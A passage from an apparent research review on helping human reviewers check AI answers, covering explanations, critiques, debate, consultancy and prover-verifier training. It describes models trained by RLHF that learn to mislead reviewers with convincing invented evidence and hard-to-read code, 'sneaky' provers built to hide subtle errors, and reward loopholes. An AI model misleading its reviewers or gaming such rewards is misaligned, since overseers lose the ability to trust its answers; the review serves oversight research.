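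The answers should come from a current model and include several hundred of its mistakes, so that the result doesn't depend on a few memorable ones. All participants would judge answers from the same set, whichever explanations they saw. They would accept or reject each answer, rate it on a scale, and mark the faulty step in any answer they rejected, which they couldn't do by judging tone alone.

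The ratings would give an ROC curve for each group. If the curves for the two-sided explanation and the warning coincide, the arguments against the answer only made people stricter. If the curve for the trace is higher than the curve for its summary, companies that show only summaries are withholding information reviewers can use.

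## What makes an explanation easy to check

ChatGPT-5's comments helped law students, who could compare them with the passage in front of them. GPT-5.1's explanations hardly helped people judge used-car prices, even though these people also had the cars' photographs and specifications. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* could account for such differences. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the reader verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem would take.

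Their example of an explanation that passes this test is a marked route through a maze. Finding a way through a large maze can take many wrong turns, but anyone can follow a marked route and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the route, the reader has to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze alone. Computer science has many problems like this, with solutions that are hard to find but quick to check.

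In the example where the explanation fails, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects and the engaging theme. The highlighted words are positive, but the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. To discover this, the reader has to read the whole review, which was the original task.

Highlighting can also pass the test, but only if the highlighted text is enough to decide the question. For example, if the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia settles it.

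Some checks work in only one direction. If a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that route fails, but another route may work. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a single marked route proves little. Fok and Weld conjecture that marking the shortest route to each exit would help. The reader would still have to trust that these routes were the shortest, because a route that crosses no walls can be a detour.

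When checking is easy, even a bad AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and use their own in the rest, which raises their accuracy to 82% and 55%.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tasks where they judged that the explanations did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence score were enough to produce the improvement without an explanation.

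The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. At least one of the five successes is doubtful. In that experiment, by Bowman and colleagues, people questioned a language model before answering. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Fok and Weld also count law-school questions among the tasks where explanations don't let people check the answer, yet ChatGPT-5's explanations later worked well on them. The theory needs a measure of checking effort that doesn't depend on whether the explanation worked.

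### Five maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied that effort directly. In their model, people weigh two strategies. Relying on the AI takes almost no effort but leads to mistakes when the AI is wrong. Engaging with the task, by solving it or by checking the AI's answer, takes effort but avoids some of those mistakes. A simple version is that checking is worthwhile when

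(accuracy with checking − accuracy without) × value of a right answer > cost of checking

If the AI is right 80% of the time, a perfect check raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. That is worth a fifth of a cent if a right answer earns 1 cent, and 10 cents if it earns 50 cents. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same check is worth only half a cent when a right answer earns 50 cents. People may therefore skip checks for sensible reasons, and they have less reason to check as the AI improves.

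The researchers tested the model on 731 online participants. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was real. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. The five studies changed different parts of the calculation:

1. Task difficulty. People solved mazes on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Half saw only the recommended exit, and half also saw the AI's route marked on the maze.
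2. Explanation difficulty. Another group saw the same kind of route in words ("left, up, right, up").
3. Obvious errors. In two small groups, the marked route either stopped at the first wall it crossed or turned blue from there on.
4. Pay. Right answers on the hardest mazes earned 1 cent or 50 cents.
5. Perceived value. People chose between a maze with only the AI's recommendation, for a reward of 100 credits, and a maze with an explanation too, for fewer credits. The offer changed with each choice until it settled at the point where they valued the two equally.

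The table shows the main effects on overreliance. Negative numbers mean less overreliance. The units appear to be log-odds, in which case −1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong answer fell to about a sixth.

| Comparison | Change in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Marked route against none, easy mazes | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
| Marked route against none, medium mazes | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
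| Marked route against none, hard mazes | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Marked route against written route, medium mazes | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
| Marked route against written route, hard mazes | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| 50 cents against 1 cent, hard mazes | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |

Marked routes clearly reduced overreliance on hard mazes, and the fourth study found this again. The evidence that they help more as mazes get harder is weaker, because the intervals for the easy and medium mazes include the effect found for the hard ones. The fifth study gives the idea some independent support. People gave up about 17 more credits for a marked route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a marked route than for a written one. (A hundred credits were worth 10 cents at most.)

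The result for written routes is the most useful one for judging prose. When the AI was wrong, the written routes crossed walls just as the marked routes did, but they didn't reduce overreliance compared with showing no explanation. An error on the page doesn't help readers if it is hard to find, and this may limit the benefit of long reasoning traces.

None of the 15 people who saw the blue lines accepted any of the three wrong answers they were each shown. The sample is small, so a true acceptance rate of up to about 7% would be consistent with this result. The design is also a poor model for real explanations, because software that changes the line's color in the right place must already have detected that the AI crossed a wall, and it could then reject the answer itself.

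These studies focused on overreliance, which also falls if people merely become more suspicious of the AI. But in an exploratory analysis, the marked routes also raised accuracy on hard mazes. The AI was right 80% of the time, so suspicion alone would probably have lowered accuracy. The marked routes probably helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

The larger limitation is that the researchers designed the explanations to reveal errors. Every wrong recommendation came with a route that crossed a wall, because any complete route to a false exit in a maze has to cross one. But a language model that argues for the wrong drug can leave out the faulty step or support it with an invented fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations, which AI systems don't provide in practice. Their experiments show that people use errors that are easy to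 find, but not how often real explanations contain such errors.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can make it harder to rely on the AI without thinking, instead of making checking easier. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing. For example, people might have to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, or wait before seeing an explanation.

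Forcing made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice, as Vasconcelos and colleagues recount. This underreliance fits Berger and colleagues' finding that people who had already reached a different answer usually kept it. Buçinca's participants also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to choose a design by how people rate it.

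Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice doesn't make the explanation easier to check, and a reviewer who can't solve the problem can only guess.

### Critiques and invented flaws

A model that argues for its own answer may not point out the weak step, but a second model can look for it and write a critique, an account of what is wrong with the answer. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. It did better than individual human reviewers, but people working with it did no better than the model alone, according to Jain and colleagues.

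Critics also report flaws that don't exist. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones. A reader who rejects every answer it objects to would have a d′ of about 1.4 without understanding any of the objections. But if 95 of 100 answers are correct, about 28 of the critic's 32 objections are false. A critic told to object to everything gives that reader no information. Readers therefore have to check whether each alleged flaw is real, so a critique needs to be easy to check for the same reason that an explanation does.

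Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when this works, using AI models in every role. One model solved a programming or visual logic problem and argued for its solution. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a judge that didn't see the critic's response.

In three of five sets of models, adding the critic reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed its rejection of correct ones, so the judge got better at telling them apart. The other two sets showed no gain. In those sets, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of checking them. Letting the two sides reply to each other brought no measurable improvement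 over a single critique.

Elasky and colleagues had only five sets of models, so the two conditions they identify (a better-informed critic and a judge who checks) are a hypothesis. A hurried human reviewer could easily fail to check.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Debate is meant to make lies harder to defend, because an opponent can expose them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. They assign the consultant's answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

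Early results with human judges were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that neither one nor two rounds of argument helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters read the text but hid it from the judges, who did better with debate than with consultancy. Many of the errors in consultancy occurred because consultants obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate had a similar advantage with AI debaters. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, whereas stronger consultants made them less accurate, because judges agreed with the consultants more often whether or not the consultants were right.

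*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on subjects where people already have opinions. Its 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease, and half were skeptical. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite.

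Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. The results for consultancy also show how often judges' verdicts matched the consultant's position before and after they heard from it:

| Judge's verdict | Matched a correct consultant | Matched a wrong consultant | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the consultancy | 61.9% | 39.1% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
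| After the consultancy | 83.9% | 62.6% | 0.67 | −0.66 |

One-sided argument again made people much more willing to agree but barely better at telling when they should. Debate has no single position to accept, but if judges leaned toward neither answer, the rise in accuracy corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.7 to 1.05.

The comparison still favors debate in one respect, because its consultant is wrong half the time and real advisers aren't. At the acceptance rates in the table, judges would reach more accurate final verdicts with a consultant that is right more than about 70% of the time than they did with debate. They would do so mostly by deferring to the consultant, and would catch only 37% of its errors. With debate, judges who don't know which side the AI favors and lean neither way would reject about 70% of wrong answers. The case for debate is therefore stronger as a way to catch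 errors than as a way to raise accuracy when the adviser is good.

Recchia and colleagues gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a chatbot whose initial answers were right on three of the four, and half the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI alone. The arguments had no significant effect overall, but in an exploratory analysis, people who read them did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

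Catching those errors was still hard. Across both groups, people correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the chatbot to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from several replies.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, in which 507 human judges chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements in three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancies.

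These figures make debate look better than it probably is. The percentages imply only 92 judges in the main debate condition, and their initial accuracy was well below 50%. If that was partly bad luck, their accuracy would have moved back toward 50% even if they had just guessed again. Two more groups read debates on the question they had just answered, before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Combining all three groups gives a steadier estimate. Their roughly 324 judges went from 48% right to 59%, which is clearly better than chance. The final gap between these judges and the 80 or so in the consultancies is about 10 points, with a margin of error of 12.

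Combining the judges' votes improved accuracy further. When the researchers combined votes within small groups, weighting each by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy beyond the gain from the debate.

### What the debaters know

Debate's advantage in the experiments of Michael and Khan depended partly on hiding the text from the judges. A debater who can read the story can quote the decisive line. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrank when judges could see the passage, which suggests that some of it came from debaters finding evidence. Reviewers can get that help from quotations without any argument. Rahman's debaters also had sources to draw on, so the same effect may explain part of their result.

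Human judges still improved when Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no hidden text, though Claude had far more knowledge of the subjects than the judges did. In one debate, the debater defending the false answer claimed that American policy in the 1970s was to fund exploratory research into supersonic flight, which then proved unworkable. The other debater replied that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who has heard of Concorde can use that reply as a check, even without knowing anything about American aviation policy. This kind of check requires the judge to recognize something in at least one side's case.

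AI judges, whose training probably covered many of the facts already, gained less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Together with Elasky's results, this suggests that opposition helps when one side contributes something the judge lacks but can recognize as true. That contribution can come from text the judge can't see, from greater knowledge, or from being better at spotting mistakes.

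### Problems the reviewer can't solve

Time and guidance are not enough to make an answer checkable. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each, on surgery, law and Lojban. The freelancers had about 20 minutes per question to research online. Half also received a list of things to look up, such as the exact meaning of the Lojban word *klaku*. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought at least one suggestion was likely to lead a nonexpert in the right direction.

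People with the list got 73% right and people without it got 74%. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Doing research also made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out mathematically what a successful check would need. It must have a known chance of exposing a false claim whatever the model says, and the person must be able to carry it out reliably. Some problems do allow this. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large grids of numbers, A and B, to get C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a reviewer can pick a random column of zeros and ones, r, and test whether

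A × (B × r) = C × r

A correct C always passes the test, and a wrong one fails at least half the time, so a wrong C has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests. The reviewer only has to do much simpler arithmetic. But people make slips. If reviewers carry out each test correctly 95% of the time, they will do all five correctly, and so be sure to pass a correct C, only 77% of the time.

Splitting an argument into small steps doesn't always make it easier to check. If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one, a reviewer who checks requirements at random has to check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. In an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people each judged a single step of an argument. They caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments varied so much that the combined verdicts were unreliable.

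A proof-checking program can verify a mathematical proof if a model writes it in a form the program can read. The reviewer then only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original claim. Nobody has a comparable test for a diagnosis or a legal argument.

An experiment could test whether checkable explanations exist for such problems. It would have to start with reviewers who do no better than chance on their own. As in the test proposed earlier, half the answers would be right and half wrong, and a strong model would argue equally hard for both. Reviewers would see either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation, a critique or a debate, and they would have the same sources and the same amount of time in each condition. They would again have to identify the flaw in any answer they rejected. In the critique condition, false objections to correct answers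 would count against the critic.

The experimenters would then repeat the test with stronger models producing the arguments. A steady discrimination gain as the models improved would be good evidence that reviewers could check the explanations for that kind of problem. If the gain shrank toward zero, reviewers had probably been relying on clumsy mistakes that better models no longer make. That result would count only against the formats tested, since someone might still find a better way to present the same argument.

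## Training models to help reviewers spot errors

How easy an explanation is to check depends partly on what the model was rewarded for during training. Developers commonly reward outputs that human raters approve of. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the raters' judgments. Developers then train the original model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings.

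If a good rating just means that the reviewer accepted the answer, the model's average reward is the share of its answers that reviewers accept:

approval = p × H + (1 − p) × F

Here p is the share of answers that are correct. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of acceptance from F to H, so each extra percentage point of accuracy adds H − F points of approval. If reviewers can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, H equals F and greater accuracy doesn't raise approval. The invented reviewer accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so raising the model's accuracy from 70% to 80% raises its approval from 68% to 72%. Attaching explanation A to the original answers raises approval from 68% to 83%.

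### Approval without accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models this way and had people judge the results. One model, based on Llama-2-7B, answered questions about long stories and articles by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote programs for difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

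The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on general human preferences between chatbot answers, and the other on human judgments of arguments for this task. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Then 35 freelancers judged answers to the reading questions. They could see the full passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run the code. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

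| Reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

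Acceptance of wrong answers rose by as much as 24.1 points on the reading questions and by 18.3 on programs, while the models' accuracy barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses these results, reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points under the general reward. Combined with the changes in approval and in the reviewers' error rate, this implies that 9.3 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval went to wrong answers and 0.1 to right ones. Reviewers therefore became worse at telling right answers from wrong, which is a worse result than ordinary explanations usually produce, since those tend to make reviewers readier to accept all answers.

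Reviewers worked about as hard after the models were trained as before. Those checking reading answers used the full three minutes in both cases, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540). But the errors were harder to see after training. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and then the other, and its made-up evidence was sometimes irrelevant. After training, it argued consistently and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The trained coding model used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs failed nearly three-quarters of the official tests but passed every test the reviewer wrote. The earlier model's program for the same problem was better, passing 58% of the official tests, but it failed the first test the reviewer wrote.

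Rewarding a model for correct answers avoids teaching it to mislead, but doesn't teach it to write explanations that reviewers can use. Wen and colleagues also trained models with this reward. Accuracy improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the other rewards. On the reading task, however, the reward didn't depend on the explanations, which were generally unconvincing and left many reviewers unsure.

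### A critique and a partial replication

The experiment had flaws that make its results hard to apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had meant to build on the work, but noticed that their retrained reading model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

The code had cut each story to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) before it reached the model. GPT-4o rated about 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened stories. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was correct.

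Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in the LessWrong version of the critique. They note that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. But they hadn't mentioned either choice in their paper, where they presented the training as standard practice.

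The formula for approval explains both results. A reward model that hasn't seen the story can't tell right answers from wrong, so H is close to F and accuracy barely raises approval. With the story, the gap between H and F is wider and accuracy is rewarded. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF does when raters have the information they need, and better evidence about what it does when they lack it. An overseer whose problems are too hard to judge is much like a reward model without the story.

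The replication also leaves the main question for reviewers open, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human tests. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes errors, and nobody has measured whether people accept them more readily after the corrected training. The programming result has held up better so far. Cutting affected only about a third of the coding problems, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the programming result.

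### A reward for discrimination

A better reward would pay the model for moving reviewers toward the truth. Suppose a reviewer sees an answer and gives the probability that it is right, p₀. The reviewer then reads the explanation and gives a new probability, p. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

(p₀ − y)² − (p − y)²

The reward is the squared error of the reviewer's first judgment minus the squared error of the second. If an explanation raises the reviewer's probability that the answer is right from 0.6 to 0.8, the reward is 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12 when the answer is right and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 when it is wrong. An approval reward of p − p₀ would be +0.20 in both cases.

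Now suppose that six answers in ten are right and the reviewer starts at 0.6 for all of them. Three kinds of explanation would then earn the following average rewards:

| Explanation | p for right answers | p for wrong answers | Approval reward | Discrimination reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises every answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Casts doubt on every answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
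| Exposes the errors | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.00 | +0.18 |

The discrimination reward is positive only for the explanation that helps reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones, and it penalizes blanket praise and blanket doubt equally. The approval reward for that explanation is zero.

The squared error works here because it is a proper scoring rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines a proper rule as one that gives forecasters an incentive to report what they really believe. If answers of some kind are right with probability q, the average reward for an explanation works out as

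(p₀ − q)² − (p − q)²

which is highest when p = q. The model does best when its explanation leaves the reviewer exactly as confident as the evidence warrants.

Reviewers need the same incentive to report honestly, or p won't mean anything. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a reviewer who claimed to be certain earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who said "unsure" earned $2. A reviewer with only a 50% chance of being right would still expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as probabilities. Anyone who trains a model on reviewers' probabilities would have to pay reviewers by a proper scoring rule instead.

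The reward has two loopholes. If reviewers start out overconfident, a model can earn reward with a general warning. When they give every answer a 0.8 probability of being right but only 60% are right, moving every estimate to 0.6 earns 0.04 per answer without helping anyone find an error. Telling reviewers the AI's accuracy at the start removes most of this gain. A model can also earn reward by stating its own confidence accurately, which is the earlier objection about confidence signals. Showing reviewers the stated confidence before recording p₀ limits the reward to what the explanation adds.

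### Fixed answers and known labels

The answer has to be fixed before the model writes the explanation, because a model that controlled both would learn to pick convincing wrong answers and then debunk them. An explanation's average reward is at most (p₀ − q)², the squared gap between the reviewer's first impression (p₀) and the truth (q). If an answer initially looks 90% likely to be right, the explanation's reward is at most 0.01 when the answer is right, but can reach 0.81 when the answer is wrong and the explanation exposes the error.

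*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) offers a partial solution for models that must choose an answer and report their confidence in it. If the reward is only a scoring rule for confidence, a model that reports 0% confidence in an answer sure to be wrong scores as well as one that reports 100% confidence in an answer sure to be right. Adding a large enough bonus for correct answers fixes this, as long as the penalty for misplaced confidence has an upper limit. For example, with a squared-error penalty and a bonus of 1, a model that gives an answer with probability q of being right and reports q as its confidence scores q² on average, so likelier answers always score higher. But this reward uses only the model's own reported confidence, so it doesn't measure whether a reader learned anything from the explanation.

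The reward also needs labels, y, from a source other than the reviewer. If y is the reviewer's verdict, an explanation that convinces the reviewer of a wrong answer earns a positive reward, and the scheme goes back to rewarding approval. As with measuring discrimination, labels are scarcest for the work that overseers most need help with.

### Training on a simulated reader

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the reward closest to this one. The researchers wanted a model to write paragraphs that leave readers appropriately sure of each claim. They first sampled many paragraphs on a topic from Llama 2 7B and had another model summarize them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. They trained Llama to write such summaries, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. In this stage, a reader gets a question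 related to the paragraph and assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. This is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

In tests with people and with AI readers, forecasts based on the trained model's text were much better calibrated than forecasts based on text from models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. But better calibration doesn't necessarily mean that readers are better at telling right answers from wrong, and the model relied mainly on phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance".

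In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) instead trained a speaker model using a listener model's decisions to accept or reject its answers to trivia questions. They ranked accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one as equally good, rejecting a right answer as worse, and accepting a wrong one as worst. They blanked out the answer itself so that the listener had to judge by how the response was written.

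They then tested the result on five online workers, leaving out questions to which the workers knew the answers. From the published counts:

| Speaker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 | 32 of 42 | 0.27 | −0.85 |
| After training | 30 of 37 | 17 of 41 | 1.10 | −0.33 |

The gain in d′ is about 0.8, with a margin of error of 0.9, so the result is promising but far from settled. The gain came from better confidence signals, since the listener had nothing else to go on. The trained model hedged more, sometimes said it didn't know, and took a more authoritative tone when it was right. Asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it gave its confidence as 100% and its rationale as "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Training also changed the answers themselves, and some of the wrong answers that people stopped accepting had become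 admissions of ignorance.

### Prover-verifier training

Kirchner and colleagues aimed at solutions that a reader can check. Their method borrows from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. A good proof system has two properties:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
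- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, whoever wrote it.

In the terms used so far, completeness requires a hit rate of 100% and soundness requires a false-alarm rate of zero. Soundness is a much stricter standard than the false-alarm rate in an ordinary experiment, because it must hold against provers trying to deceive the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against provers of the same kind as the honest one, and they aim only to come close to both properties.

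They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems with known answers. The prover is one language model with two roles. Its instructions make it either "helpful", which means solving the problem correctly, or "sneaky", which means slipping in a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The verifier is a much smaller model, in the main run a thousandth of the prover's size as measured by the computation used to train it. It gives each solution a score V for how likely it is to be correct. Training goes in rounds:

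1. Train the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. Its loss for each pair is −log σ(V_right − V_wrong), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the right solution scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores one point lower, 1.31. (A small extra term keeps the scores centered on zero.)
2. Train the prover by reinforcement learning on other problems, assigning it each role half the time. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and any solution that the verifier scores below the batch average gets −1. One that scores above average earns its margin over the average if it fits the role, and loses that margin if it doesn't. So a convincing right solution pays in the helpful role, and a convincing wrong one pays in the sneaky role.
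3. Stop when the sneaky solutions look as convincing to the verifier as the helpful ones.
4. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting points and begin again.

Each round thus gives the next verifier new examples of errors that fooled the last one. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and the errors in them became subtler. In one late example, three rooms with a total of 1,150 square feet need painting, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution is correct except that it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three.

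Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of this game, the stable outcomes are exactly those with both completeness and soundness. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution and that training finds the best strategy. Neither assumption holds for real language models, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

The results depended on the reward and the size of the verifier. When the reward put fitting the role ahead of convincing the verifier, the helpful and sneaky provers settled into recognizably different styles. A verifier can then score well by recognizing the style without checking any math, much as a human reader might go by tone. A verifier one ten-thousandth the size of the prover led to garbled solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were accurate but hard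 to read. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. But if the verifier has to be weaker than the prover by the right amount, nobody knows how weak it should be to stand in for a person.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that are easier for a small model to check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from different stages of training. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgments.

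People were noticeably worse at judging solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. That model solved each problem in several ways within one response, and its text eventually became almost unintelligible. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds of prover-verifier training. Half the solutions were wrong, so accepting more of them could not by itself have raised accuracy.

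But the trained prover's solutions ended up only about as easy to judge as those from the starting model, which had learned from human-written math. Prover-verifier training made the model better at math while keeping its solutions readable. At each stage, people judged wrong solutions written by that version of the model, so part of the change in their accuracy may come from errors that were easier or harder to spot.

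Kirchner and colleagues report in their summary that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, which would mean that tricks learned against a small model also work on people. This result needs more caution because it comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, which the researchers warn had a flawed design. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have changed their accuracy. Practice made a large difference to the fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study. The same pilot produced the human results for the verifier as large as the prover, and for a version that rewarded only convincing the verifier.

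The 45-second limit is also an artificial handicap, since most adults could solve these problems themselves in a few minutes. A well-organized solution may help people who lack time much more than it helps people who don't understand the subject.

### The accuracy cost and a separate translator

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover trained for checkable solutions solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. They suspected that it came from using the same text as both the model's working and its proof, and suggested that a second model could rewrite the working for readers.

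Kim and Lee built that second model in February 2026. A solver is trained only to be correct and is then frozen. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and loses reward if the final answer changes. A sneaky translator is given the true answer so that it can avoid it, and writes a convincing case for a different answer. The verifier trains on the output of both translators.

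They used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators, and a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original method | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy has therefore almost disappeared, though requiring the translator to keep the answer nearly guarantees this. The comparison with the original method is less informative, because Kim and Lee's version of that method lost 35 percentage points, while Kirchner and colleagues' lost about 20. Kim and Lee note that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have held it back.

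No people have judged the translations, so we don't know whether they help reviewers. Kim and Lee report only that they became shorter and more structured. The setup is a good place to test the discrimination reward because the answer is fixed first, but Kim and Lee used a different reward. The translator writes four versions for each solver answer, and any version the verifier rates as less convincing than average gets −2. If the solver was wrong, a more convincing version is also penalized, but with four versions the penalty is always less than 2. So by the published formula, a version that exposes the solver's mistake gets a lower reward than one that hides it, and the verifier has to catch the mistake without the translator's help. Under the scoring-rule reward, the translator would gain by revealing the mistake.

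*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) takes the idea further from human reviewers by applying it to a pair of AI agents, one that searches for evidence and one that answers from it. It replaces the sneaky agent with noise added to good evidence, so that the answering agent learns not to give up when the evidence is hard to use. This addresses the error of rejecting good evidence, which is the opposite of accepting a false claim.

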